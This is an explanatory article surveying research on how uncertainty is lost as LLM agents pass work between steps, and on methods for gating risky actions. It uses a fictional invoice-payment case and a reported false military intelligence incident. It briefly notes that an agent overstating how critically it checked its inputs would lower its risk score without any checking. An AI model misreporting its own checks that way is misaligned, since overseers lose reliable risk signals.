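# Tracking where an AI agent's uncertainty comes from and using that history to decide which actions it may take

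## How an AI agent reaches an action through a chain of uncertain steps

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, a program that generates text, uses tools to carry out a task. It may search a database, run code, send a message or make a payment. It works in many steps, and in a late step it often acts on something it only guessed earlier. Researchers have proposed several ways of tracking where an agent's uncertainty comes from and using that history to decide which actions the agent may take. The field is young. For *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) gathered 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and found hardly any published before 2024 that were about agents. Researchers have tested much of the newer work on small models or constructed cases.

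### The agent loop

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, uses the working definition of an AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The program around the model sends it a prompt, a text made up of instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either writes a final reply or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the program executes it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model replies to the user instead of requesting another call.

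Each item in the Codex prompt has a role label, such as "user" or "assistant", which sets how much weight its content should have. The label does not record whether anyone has checked the content. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, and the agent continues from that list.

A trajectory is the full sequence of steps, tool results and actions in one run. An agent pipeline is a chain of model calls and tool calls, sometimes across several agents, in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. A handoff is the point where one step's result becomes another's input.

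Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, put the loop into mathematical form. The agent's next action depends on the state of its environment and on the last thing it observed. The next observation, from a tool or a user, depends on that action and on the state. The state includes the log of the interaction, which the model can read in full, and the contents of outside databases, which it can reach only through tool calls. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty (roughly, how widely a probability distribution spreads over the possible outcomes), the total for a run is a sum:

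U(run) = U(task and request) + Σ [ U(action | state and observation before it) + U(observation | action and state) ]

The vertical bar means "given". Each action's term is calculated with the earlier inputs held fixed, so a step can have very little uncertainty of its own even when it depends on an input that is quite likely wrong.

### An invoice with a new bank account

The following example, used throughout, is fictional. A company's agent handles a $40,000 invoice that lists a new bank account. A scan reader turns the page into text and assigns a probability of 0.90 to its reading of one digit of the account number. A lookup step finds a supplier record that is nine months old and has a 0.85 chance of still being valid. A summarising step then writes "supplier verified", and a payment step receives only that summary. The summarising and payment steps each report an uncertainty of 0.02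 about their own output.

A misread digit and an outdated record are independent possible faults, and either one would lose the whole sum. The chance that neither is present is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, but the payment step cannot calculate this from the summary. The agent can file the invoice, check further, or pay.

### Where uncertainty enters

Some uncertainty exists before the agent has done anything. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but names no country. They cite a count that found this kind of ambiguity in 56 percent of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. Training a better model does not help, because the user has the missing information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes an incomplete request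 from a gap in the model's knowledge, and warns that agents tend to be overconfident, which weakens the signals they would use to decide when to ask.

Agents do stop to ask in practice. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the company found that 35 percent of the agent's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

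Tools and stored data add other kinds of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues point out that a plausible but wrong argument in a tool call can still return a valid-looking result. The agent may then treat that result as correct in later steps. A misread digit in an account number has this effect when the wrong number also belongs to a real account. Stored information, like the supplier record, can be out of date but still relevant. Two sources can also contradict each other. More searching helps when a fact is missing, but a conflict calls for comparing the sources or passing the case to a person.

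The model cannot easily judge such inputs from its own probabilities. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by another language model. They compared the probabilities that the agent's model and the customer's model assigned to the customer's messages, and found that they differed markedly.

If an agent saves a low-confidence guess to memory without recording its confidence, it may also later retrieve that guess as a fact. Similarly, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that accept uncertain information from a peer as fact and set off a cascade of errors. Asking the model to reconsider is a weak remedy because, according to the research that Lin and colleagues review, models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback.

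### Uncertainty that more information can remove

Statisticians traditionally distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the matter itself and remains however much information is available. A standard formula separates the two using all the models that fit the training data. The total uncertainty of a prediction equals the average uncertainty within each model (the aleatoric part) plus the disagreement between the models (the epistemic part).

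The formula is hard to apply to a deployed language model because only one model is running, so there is no disagreement between models to measure. Lin and colleagues note that the calculation therefore classifies all the uncertainty as irreducible, even where the model lacks a fact. Researchers instead use substitutes such as small ensembles of adapted models.

Kirchhof and colleagues object to the distinction itself. Suppose a learner has only two plausible models left for a yes-or-no outcome, one in which the answer is certainly yes and one in which it is certainly no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it is defined by the number of plausible models left. They also cite experiments on image classifiers and similar systems in which measures of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations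 between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the measures captured nearly the same thing.

Interaction further blurs the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. At any fixed point in a conversation, the agent's information is fixed, so its remaining uncertainty looks irreducible. But if the agent can ask a question or look something up, the same uncertainty is reducible. It becomes irreducible when the agent stops asking, and reducible again if another useful question turns up. On this view, the label depends on what the agent is able and willing to do next. Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the two terms still convey a rough intention and remain useful in training, where developers must choose which examples the model learns from.

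Before acting, an agent should know whether any available step would settle its doubt, and which one. A new scan might settle the digit but would not help with the age of the supplier record. If the original invoice were lost and nobody could reach the supplier, the agent could not settle the digit, yet the number would still be 0.90, so the number alone does not show whether the doubt can be resolved. A high uncertainty score also does not always mean danger, since Oh and colleagues observe that a step may look uncertain merely because several actions would be valid.

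### Confidence in a sentence and confidence in a fact

A language model assigns probabilities directly to words. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a particular phrase, which comes from the probabilities of its successive fragments, from the probability of a meaning, which comes from grouping the phrases that express it. It also distinguishes both from a confidence figure that the model prints when asked, because that figure is itself generated text.

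A model that spreads its probability across "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" is uncertain only about wording, because all three mean the same thing. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: what sort of claim to make next, which synonym to use, and which specific piece of information to give. The measure it proposes counts only the third.

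Even a perfect measure of whether a model's summary is faithful to its input would not show whether the input is correct. "Supplier verified" may be a faithful summary of the nine-month-old record, and 0.02 may be an accurate figure for the risk that the summary is unfaithful, but that figure does not estimate whether the supplier's details still hold. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the term "object of concern" for what an uncertainty figure is about, which may be an output, the information needed to proceed, or the conditions under which the whole system operates. They warn that this object can change between steps while the figure stays the same.

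A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the statements it makes with 0.98 confidence, 98 percent are true. A system that always reports its own average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Researchers measure that ability with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

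Calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run either. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent takes two steps, and both succeed exactly when the same fair coin lands heads. A confidence of one half is correct for each step, and multiplying the two gives one quarter, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the product is still one quarter, but the run never succeeds. Multiplying works in the invoice case only because the two faults are assumed to be independent. Real steps often depend on one another. Lin and colleagues found such dependence in both models they tested in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and beyond the first few steps the product of the steps' success rates was too low.

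### Actions that an agent can and cannot take back

The same uncertainty matters more before some actions than others. Opening the wrong file wastes a moment, but sending an email to the wrong person may do lasting harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its own beliefs, which it can always roll back by cutting text from its prompt, and its changes to the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. For example, an agent that discovers its error can delete "supplier verified" from its prompt, but this doesn't undo a transfer it has already made.

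An action is reversible if the agent can restore what was there before, and irreversible if nothing can undo or compensate for its effect. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) covers the cases in between with a scale of five classes and suggests a default policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the outside world is unchanged | Act |
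| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state that the agent can write back, with no outsider having seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act alone |

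An undo command does not by itself make an action restorable. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else changed it, and the agent then restored its saved copy, erasing the other person's work in all eight trials. The classes are also hard to assign. When one of the two researchers rated 148 tools with AI assistance, the ratings matched their own draft labels in only 75 cases.

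Agents seem to take irreversible actions rarely. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of roughly a million tool calls were irreversible, and that 80 percent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude made these classifications too, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. The irreversible share seems larger among the tools available to agents, at 115 of 536 according to Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels. In the invoice case, filing is easy to reverse, a check takes time, and a payment to the wrong account can't be reversed.

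### What should travel, and what the gate should require

A gate is a check between a proposed action and its execution. It allows the action, refuses it, or sends it for more evidence or review. A gate can fail by allowing an action that it should have held back, which is called false authorization. It can also fail by being so cautious that it settles almost nothing. This second failure is measured by coverage, the share of rightly decidable cases that the gate does decide. The gate has to judge unresolved uncertainty, which is a question that bears on the result and that no later step has settled. The invoice leaves two such questions open, whether the digit is right and whether the record is valid. A completion is one way of filling in all the unresolved facts with definite values, so the invoice has four completions. Payment is safe only in the one where the digit is right and the record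 is valid.

A gate can take this uncertainty into account only if information about it reaches the gate. Propagation is the effect of uncertainty in one step on the reliability of later steps, and it happens whether or not anyone tracks it. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what each step did to it. Researchers disagree about how much of that record an agent needs, and so about whether a result should be passed on with a score, a hidden state inside the model, an itemised list of open questions, or a label that names the source. They also disagree about whether the gate should weigh the chance of a mistake against the harm it would do, or block the action until every remaining way of resolving the open questions permits it.

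## How uncertainty disappears when one step hands over to the next

In the invoice example, the doubts about the digit and the supplier record never reach the payment step. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that this loss comes from the way agents pass work between steps. A search tool needs a query, a payment system needs an account number, and a database needs a value in each field. The step that produces this input may have had several plausible candidates, but it passes on only the one it selected.

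### A choice without its alternatives

Shi and colleagues describe a step's state of belief as a probability distribution π over the things it might produce. The interface, which is the format in which one step gives its result to another, turns that distribution into a single output:

Φ(π) = y*

In the simplest case, Φ picks the most probable option. Suppose an agent is choosing between three search queries. In one state it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Both states produce the first query, so the search tool receives the same text whether the agent strongly preferred that query or barely did. The entropy is about 0.33 bits in the first state and 1.58 bits in the second, close to the maximum for three options, and it falls to zero in both once the agent has chosen. Shi and colleagues suggest this drop in entropy as a rough measure of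 what the handoff removes, though they note that it misses some kinds of loss.

They call the effect on later steps "confidence laundering". A doubtful decision takes on a form that looks reliable, so later steps rely on it more than they should. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled-in data field looks as if someone has checked it. In one of their constructed examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent's summary mentions only Zimmer and his birth in Germany, so the next step has no sign that the question was ambiguous or that choosing Howard would have led to a different answer.

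A few months earlier, *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) made the related argument that passing a claim through a tool does not make it better justified. It argued that typical agent designs can still treat the claim as if it were, however good the model or its calibration is. The argument is conceptual and is not supported by experiments.

### Passing uncertainty on and estimating it again

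A later step can still assess the risk of what it receives. Shi and colleagues call this re-estimation, and distinguish it from passing on the original uncertainty. If the later step calculates a risk score from the output alone, the same output always gets the same score, so the score cannot distinguish the agent that was 95 percent sure of its query from the one that was 36 percent sure. In practice, a later step often has other information, such as the user's question or the search results, and may detect that the evidence is weak, but this information does not show how close the earlier choice of query was.

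Shi and colleagues tested how much a later step can recover. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, use a web search tool to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several sources. They ran each question 20 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and labelled the question high-uncertainty if the answers were widely spread. A second component then had to distinguish the high-uncertainty questions from the others.

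This component had an AUROC of 0.618 when given only the final answer (0.5 is chance). Every kind of added signal raised the AUROC, and a signal from the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes while generating text, raised it the most, to 0.874. The model was highly uncertain on 78 percent of the easy questions in HotpotQA and 77 percent of the hard ones, so the dataset's difficulty labels could not replace such a signal.

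The model's answers were very inconsistent, with about eight different meanings on average among the 20 it gave to each question. The researchers chose this model partly because its uncertainty varied visibly from question to question, which might not be true of a stronger model. Their labels record whether the answers varied, not whether they were wrong. The second component only predicted these labels, so the test does not show that losing the signal led to worse decisions.

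In another comparison, one closer to behaviour, Shi and colleagues measured how overconfident later steps were with and without an uncertainty signal. Later steps were less overconfident with the signal in every language model they tested, but they do not explain in the text how they measured overconfidence, so it is hard to judge the size or importance of the effect.

The signal also has to be accurate. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, models that solved mazes together did better when they exchanged calibrated probabilities than when they exchanged only their chosen actions. This advantage could disappear when the probabilities were biased.

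### What happens to uncertainty in a relay

*Lost in Communication*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests the simplest possible handoff, in which one agent (the orchestrator) relays a reply from another (the subagent). The researchers scored both agents with four standard estimators of how unsure a model is about its own output. They used three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' scores correlated only weakly, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed. They call this "vanishing uncertainty".

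The result makes sense because an orchestrator that repeats a guess can have almost no uncertainty about which words to write when they are already in its prompt. Its low uncertainty score, like the 0.02 in the invoice example, describes only its own step, so a gate that checks only the last agent's score would miss uncertainty from earlier steps.

A weak correlation between scores doesn't show that the orchestrator would trust the reply if asked to assess it directly, or that it would act on the reply unwisely.

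Doubt can disappear from the wording as well. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes five studies modelled on the telephone game, in which AI systems passed texts along a chain. Texts that started with different degrees of certainty converged on a moderately confident tone. A heavily hedged guess would therefore tend to sound more certain by the end of such a chain, and a well-established fact less certain, so the last reader would struggle to tell them apart by tone.

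### How a false number becomes harder to check

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tracks false numbers through a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into prose, and a Reviewer checks whether the report is consistent. Each later agent sees only the previous agent's text, without confidence scores or source documents.

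A program planted the errors by altering two or three numbers in the Researcher's output for each question before any other agent saw it. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. This produced 346 errors across 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about company filings.

Singh and Pawar describe an error passing through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. In their example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3 percent increase from the false number. The Writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent.

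In the first experiment, all four agents used the small model GPT-4o-mini, and the larger GPT-4o checked each agent's output for suspicious figures without seeing the filings. It caught 72.0 percent of the errors in the Researcher's output but only 50.9 percent in the Reviewer's. Some of this decline may have a harmless cause, since GPT-4o can't find an altered number that a later agent has left out. In another experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, 60.7 percent of the errors remained in the final report.

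The researchers then added a check at each of the three handoffs. A program compared the numbers in the text with reference values and passed any corrections to the next agent. They say an error "escapes" a handoff if the program misses it.

| Boundary | Change in the error's form | Errors that escaped, as a share of all 346 | Errors still in the text before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | Raw fact to derived figure | 24.6% | 96.8% |
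| Analyst to Writer | Derived figure to narrative | 48.3% | 70.2% |
| Writer to Reviewer | Narrative to invisible | 89.3% | 24.6% |

A program that had the correct values did the checking, so these rates do not measure how often agents overlook errors. The rates also exaggerate how quickly errors become impossible to catch, because each is a share of all 346 errors, including those that had already disappeared from the text. Only about a quarter of the errors remained at the last boundary, so the program could not have caught many more than that.

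Singh and Pawar multiply the three rates to predict that 10.6 percent of errors will reach the final report, but 16.2 percent did. They attribute the gap to numbers that the program failed to match because of rounding or a change of format. The checks also mostly caught the same errors. The first caught 75.4 percent, and all three together caught 76.9 percent. Multiplying the rates assumes instead that missing an error at one boundary does not affect the chance of catching it at the next.

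They also report that 58.4 percent of errors survived when the only check came at the end, and conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But their final check could flag errors and not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced the number that survived.

The experiment shows that each rewrite of a claim can remove the form that made it checkable. This problem is related to the loss of uncertainty, but the experiment does not measure that loss itself because no agent was ever unsure about the planted numbers. Singh and Pawar did not test typed records, which keep values in named fields and might prevent some of this rewriting.

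### A false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

A similar sequence of steps nearly led to a military operation in 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, describes the case. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program circulated across the US military, which made plans to intercept the ship. CNN cited four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

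The fullest account of the intermediate steps here comes second-hand from *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a personal newsletter's summary of the CNN report. In this account, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public shipping data with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to put the conclusion into the standard format of an intelligence report, which officers are trained to treat as vetted. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air. Officials stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after someone checked the report and found that the identification was false.

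The ship's name, owner and actual cargo are not public, and neither is the chatbot's name. The Pentagon did not comment. It is also unclear who approved each step and whether the report's recipients knew how the analyst had produced it.

The format seems to have given a false claim more authority than it deserved, which Shi and colleagues call laundering. But it is not clear that any uncertainty was lost in the handover. If the chatbot stated its conclusion with full confidence and the analyst believed it, there was no doubt to pass on. In that case a confidence score would not have helped, though a note that the identification came from a chatbot might have.

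### Whether a later step can spot a weak input by itself

Passing uncertainty forward matters less if later steps can recognise weak inputs. Some of Singh and Pawar's results support this objection. They asked five models, without access to the filings, to find suspicious figures in the Researcher's altered output. The weakest, Llama 3 70B, caught 51.4 percent of the errors, and the strongest, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87.0 percent. Newer models may do better.

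However, the models were judging whether a number was plausible. Qwen3.5 caught 98 percent of the altered percentages but only 86 percent of the altered dollar amounts, because a large company's costs could easily be somewhat higher or lower. The researchers did not test errors smaller than 5 percent, which would be harder to notice. They also don't report how often the models flagged correct numbers, which matters because a model that flagged everything would have caught every error.

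A plausibility check doesn't help with the misread digit on the invoice, because a wrong account number can look as normal as the right one. The payment step would need the scan reader's probability or the scan itself.

Shi and colleagues accept that re-estimation is useful and often necessary. An experiment in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) suggests that how well it works depends partly on what the later step receives. In the paper's system, sub-agents send an orchestrator a summary of their state (including any uncertainty), a request for a change of plan, and the tool results that support their report. The researchers removed each of these in turn on GAIA2, a benchmark for agents, and averaged two runs for each version. Success fell every time, most of all without the tool results, because the orchestrator could no longer assess whether a sub-agent's report was reliable.

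## Passing uncertainty forward as a score or a hidden state

One way to keep a handoff from dropping uncertainty is to attach a small signal, such as a single number or a compact set of numbers taken from the model's hidden state. Unlike a written list of open questions, a number doesn't require developers to agree on what counts as an open question and how each component should record it. It can accompany a search query, a database field or a message between agents, and a gate can compare it with a threshold before each action.

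Such a signal can also require little computation. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the risk of each output in a multi-agent system as soon as the output appears, without rerunning the task, and the number of calculations grows only in proportion to the number of outputs and the links between them. A signal learned from past runs may also reflect unrecorded uncertainty. Shi and colleagues argue that before a model commits to an answer, its hidden state may contain competing hypotheses or an unstable choice of tool. An itemised list would miss these unless some component detected them.

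### Measuring the uncertainty of one step

Every method of this kind needs an uncertainty estimate for each step. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the usual estimates into three families, based on token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence.

A token is one of the fragments in which a model generates text, and the model assigns each a probability. A common measure averages the negative logarithm of these probabilities over the L tokens of an output:

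U = −(1/L) Σ log p(token)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a U of 0.34, and three certain tokens give zero. Calculating U requires only one run, but the developer needs access to the token probabilities, and an unusual phrase raises U just as a doubtful fact does.

Repeated sampling avoids the problem of phrasing. The developer runs the same step several times, groups the outputs by meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups. Ten answers that split seven to three have an entropy of 0.88 bits, and ten that agree have an entropy of zero. This takes ten runs instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time also has an entropy of zero.

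The third option is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model that returns text and adds only a few tokens, though models tend to overstate their confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) still prefer it to token probabilities, which they consider often miscalibrated in models trained on human feedback.

These estimates are on different scales. The token measure can exceed 1, so a threshold of 0.10 has no clear meaning until someone converts the score into a probability, for instance by fitting a curve to past runs with known outcomes.

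The estimates also mostly concern the model's own output, as the 0.02 for the invoice summary does. The lookup step would copy the old supplier record correctly every time, so neither token probabilities nor repeated sampling would produce its figure of 0.15. Asking the model for its confidence might produce a figure that takes the record's date into account. Otherwise, the figure has to come from another source, such as data on how often suppliers change their bank details.

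### Combining the steps of the invoice

Suppose all four figures are available: 0.10 for the scan, 0.15 for the lookup, and 0.02 each for the summary and the payment step. The gate allows the payment if the combined figure is no higher than 0.10, so the outcome depends on how the figures are combined.

| Rule | Result | Payment allowed? | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.02 | Yes | The last step has taken all earlier doubts into account |
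| Average | 0.0725 | Yes | All steps matter equally, and a safe step can offset a doubtful one |
| Root mean square (average the squares, then take the square root) | 0.091 | Yes | Large doubts deserve extra weight, but safe steps can still offset them |
| Maximum | 0.15 | No | The run is as reliable as its weakest step, and other doubts add nothing |
| One minus the product of the two factual confidences | 1 − 0.765 = 0.235 | No | The two faults are independent, and either one ruins the result |

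The average allows the payment because the two clerical steps dilute the doubts about the digit and the record. Sixteen more routine steps with an uncertainty of 0.02 each would lower the average to about 0.03 without making the digit or the record any more certain. The maximum would stay at 0.15.

The average is also not the probability of any particular event. The probability that at least one of the two factual faults is present is 0.15 if the digit is wrong only when the record is too, 0.235 if the faults are independent, and 0.25 if they never occur together. The payment therefore fails a 10 percent limit on factual risk however the faults are related.

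Multiplication can overstate the danger in long runs. Fifty independent steps, each with a 2 percent chance of error, have a 64 percent chance of containing at least one error, but most of those steps may have no bearing on the payment. The published methods can each be read as an attempt to fix one of these simple rules, and according to their papers, they generally predict failure better than the scores they were compared against.

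### Adjusting for drift and for rare bad moments

SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) is an early example. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, start from the root mean square and give each step a weight:

U(agent) = √[ (1/N) Σ (Wᵢ Uᵢ)² ]

N is the number of steps, Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, and Wᵢ is higher when the agent seems to be in a worse situation. *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, the version Zhao, Li and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the formula but calculates Uᵢ by adding the entropy of the model's written reasoning to the entropy of its action.

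Two distances determine the weight. "Inquiry drift" measures how far the run has moved from the original question, and the "inference gap" measures how poorly a step's reasoning or action matches what the agent then observes. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether coffee helps with weight loss. The agent looks up caffeine, then appetite, then whether weight-loss programmes recommend coffee, and wrongly concludes that coffee is an effective way to lose weight. Each step has low uncertainty, but the growing drift raises the total.

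The simplest version of SAUP adds the two distances to get the weight. Another version uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers an unseen state from a series of measurements. Here the state is whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or badly off track. Zhao and colleagues chose this model because it needs relatively little training data, but people still have to label example runs. The researchers acknowledge that labeling is costly, that the labels may be wrong, and that errors in the step estimates carry through to the total.

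If the lookup had a weight of 2 and the other steps a weight of 1, the invoice's score would rise from 0.091 to 0.159 and the gate would hold the payment. But the lookup returns a supplier record, as requested, so both distances would probably be small, however old the record is. The paper also tests a version that gives later steps more weight, which would be worse for the invoice because the last two steps are the clerical ones.

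*Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* adapts SAUP to models that are available only through an API. It replaces the learned distances with signals available from the API and weights set by hand.

TRACER is closer to the maximum. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, argue that conversations between an agent and a user often fail because of a few critical episodes, such as a loop or a misunderstanding, while the rest of the conversation looks normal. An average hides these episodes. TRACER therefore calculates up to four signals for each step:

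- the average surprise of the words that carry content, leaving out common and highly predictable ones
- how closely the agent's message repeats a recent one
- how poorly a tool's result matches the agent's request
- how poorly a user's reply matches the agent's last message

The repetition signal multiplies similarity of meaning by word overlap. An agent stuck in a loop scores high on both, whereas one working through a list of customers writes similar sentences with different names, which lowers the overlap.

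The risk of a step, r, is the largest of its signals after each of the last three has been scaled by a weight. The score for the run combines the average of the riskiest steps with the single riskiest step:

TRACER = (1 − w) × (average of the riskiest K steps) + w × (highest step risk)

For the invoice, with the two riskiest steps and w = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.1375, so the gate holds the payment. Routine steps lower the score only if they enter the riskiest group, which is a fixed share of the run's steps.

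The paper also derives an upper limit on the probability of failure. This limit assumes that the chance of a breakdown at each step is at most proportional to the step's calculated risk, and that steps outside the riskiest group add little. An outdated record that triggers none of the four signals breaks the first assumption. TRACER's surprise measure also leaves out purely numeric tokens, so it would miss a model's uncertainty about a digit in an account number. If token probabilities are unavailable, Tayebati and colleagues use only the other signals.

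### Inheriting uncertainty from particular steps

Weights and maximums treat a run as a list of steps. They don't record which step relied on which. PropUQ-MAS, the method for several agents, draws the run as a graph in which each output is a point and each link leads from an earlier output to a later one that used it. If two agents exchange messages repeatedly, each message becomes a new point, so the links only ever lead forward in time. The risk of output v is:

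r(v) = 1 − (1 − u(v)) × Π [ 1 − α(p,v) × r(p) ]

Here u(v) is the chance that the agent makes an error of its own, and r(p) is the risk of an earlier output p that the agent used. The product Π covers all such outputs. The factor α(p,v) is the chance that the agent accepts p, rather than criticising it, if p is wrong. The output is correct only if the agent makes no error of its own and accepts none from others.

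In the invoice example, the summary uses the scan and the lookup. If the summarising step uses both without checking them, its risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.25. The payment step has its own 0.02 risk, which brings the total to 0.265. This is higher than the 0.235 from the two factual doubts because it includes errors in the summary and in the payment step. If the summarising step caught half of the errors it received, the final risk would fall to about 0.16.

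Nobody can observe α while the system is running, because nobody knows which inputs are wrong. Liu and colleagues instead use the agent's own report of how far it accepted each message. An agent that overstated how critically it had read the record when summarising it would therefore lower the risk score without checking anything.

The formula also assumes that the incoming errors are independent of one another and of the agent's own errors. That assumption fails when one source reaches a step by two routes. If the payment step received the scan directly as well as through the summary, the formula would count the possible misread digit twice and give 0.339, although the true risk would still be 0.265.

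RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents), the method in *From Sequence to Structure*, has a broader idea of a link. Ma and colleagues connect the current step to earlier ones through seven types of relation:

- the step immediately before
- the latest instruction or observation
- a repeated action
- a continuation of earlier reasoning
- a parallel line of reasoning
- feedback that signals a failure
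- the link to the original goal

Each link's weight depends on how informative its type is, how strong the particular connection is and how long ago the earlier step took place. The method averages the uncertainty arriving through these links, with an extra penalty if the current step has strayed from the goal, and combines the result with a fading average of the run so far. This gives the inherited uncertainty H, which it adds to the step's own uncertainty U:

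R = λᵤ U + λₕ H

The two λs set the weight of each part. R then carries over to later steps, so uncertainty from an early step can still affect a later one that looks confident by itself.

H is mainly an average, so inheriting from two equally doubtful inputs gives no worse a score than inheriting from one. If two independent inputs each have a 0.15 chance of being wrong, their average is still 0.15, although the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.28. The weights fade with time, which assumes that older doubts matter less, but a misread digit stays wrong however long the run continues. RUPA also infers most links from features such as text similarity, so a link may not reflect an actual use of the earlier result. It judges tool results by visible trouble, such as a failed call, an empty reply or conflicting feedback, and an outdated supplier record may show none of these.

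UProp makes the most precise distinction between a step's own uncertainty and what it inherits. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, write yₜ for the decision at step t and x for the task:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σ I(yₜ ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

In this formula, H is entropy and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one decision reduces the uncertainty about another. The first term is the uncertainty that remains when all the earlier decisions are known, called intrinsic uncertainty. The sum of I over the earlier steps is the inherited part, called extrinsic uncertainty.

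Suppose an agent finds two supplier records that list different accounts, picks one at random and always pays the account in the record it picked. There is one bit of uncertainty about which account it will pay until it picks a record, and none afterwards. The payment step therefore inherits all of its uncertainty from the choice of record, and measuring the uncertainty added by the payment step alone would give zero.

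Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every path the agent might take, so UProp estimates it from samples. By default it generates ten complete runs, and at each step it draws ten possible decisions, follows one and compares it with the rest. The more the alternatives differ from the chosen decision, the more uncertainty the next step inherits. Duan and colleagues found that intrinsic uncertainty was usually prominent in the first few steps and that the inherited part dominated afterwards. The inherited part grows partly because the formula adds a term at each step, and they correct for length when scoring a whole run.

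UProp notes that too few samples can distort the estimate and that sampling causes delay. Repeating a run is also impractical if its steps send messages or move money. UProp assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same observations, so it measures how much the agent's choices vary but not whether its tools are right. If the scan reader returned the same wrong digit in all ten runs, that error would add nothing to the score.

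### Keeping the reason with the number

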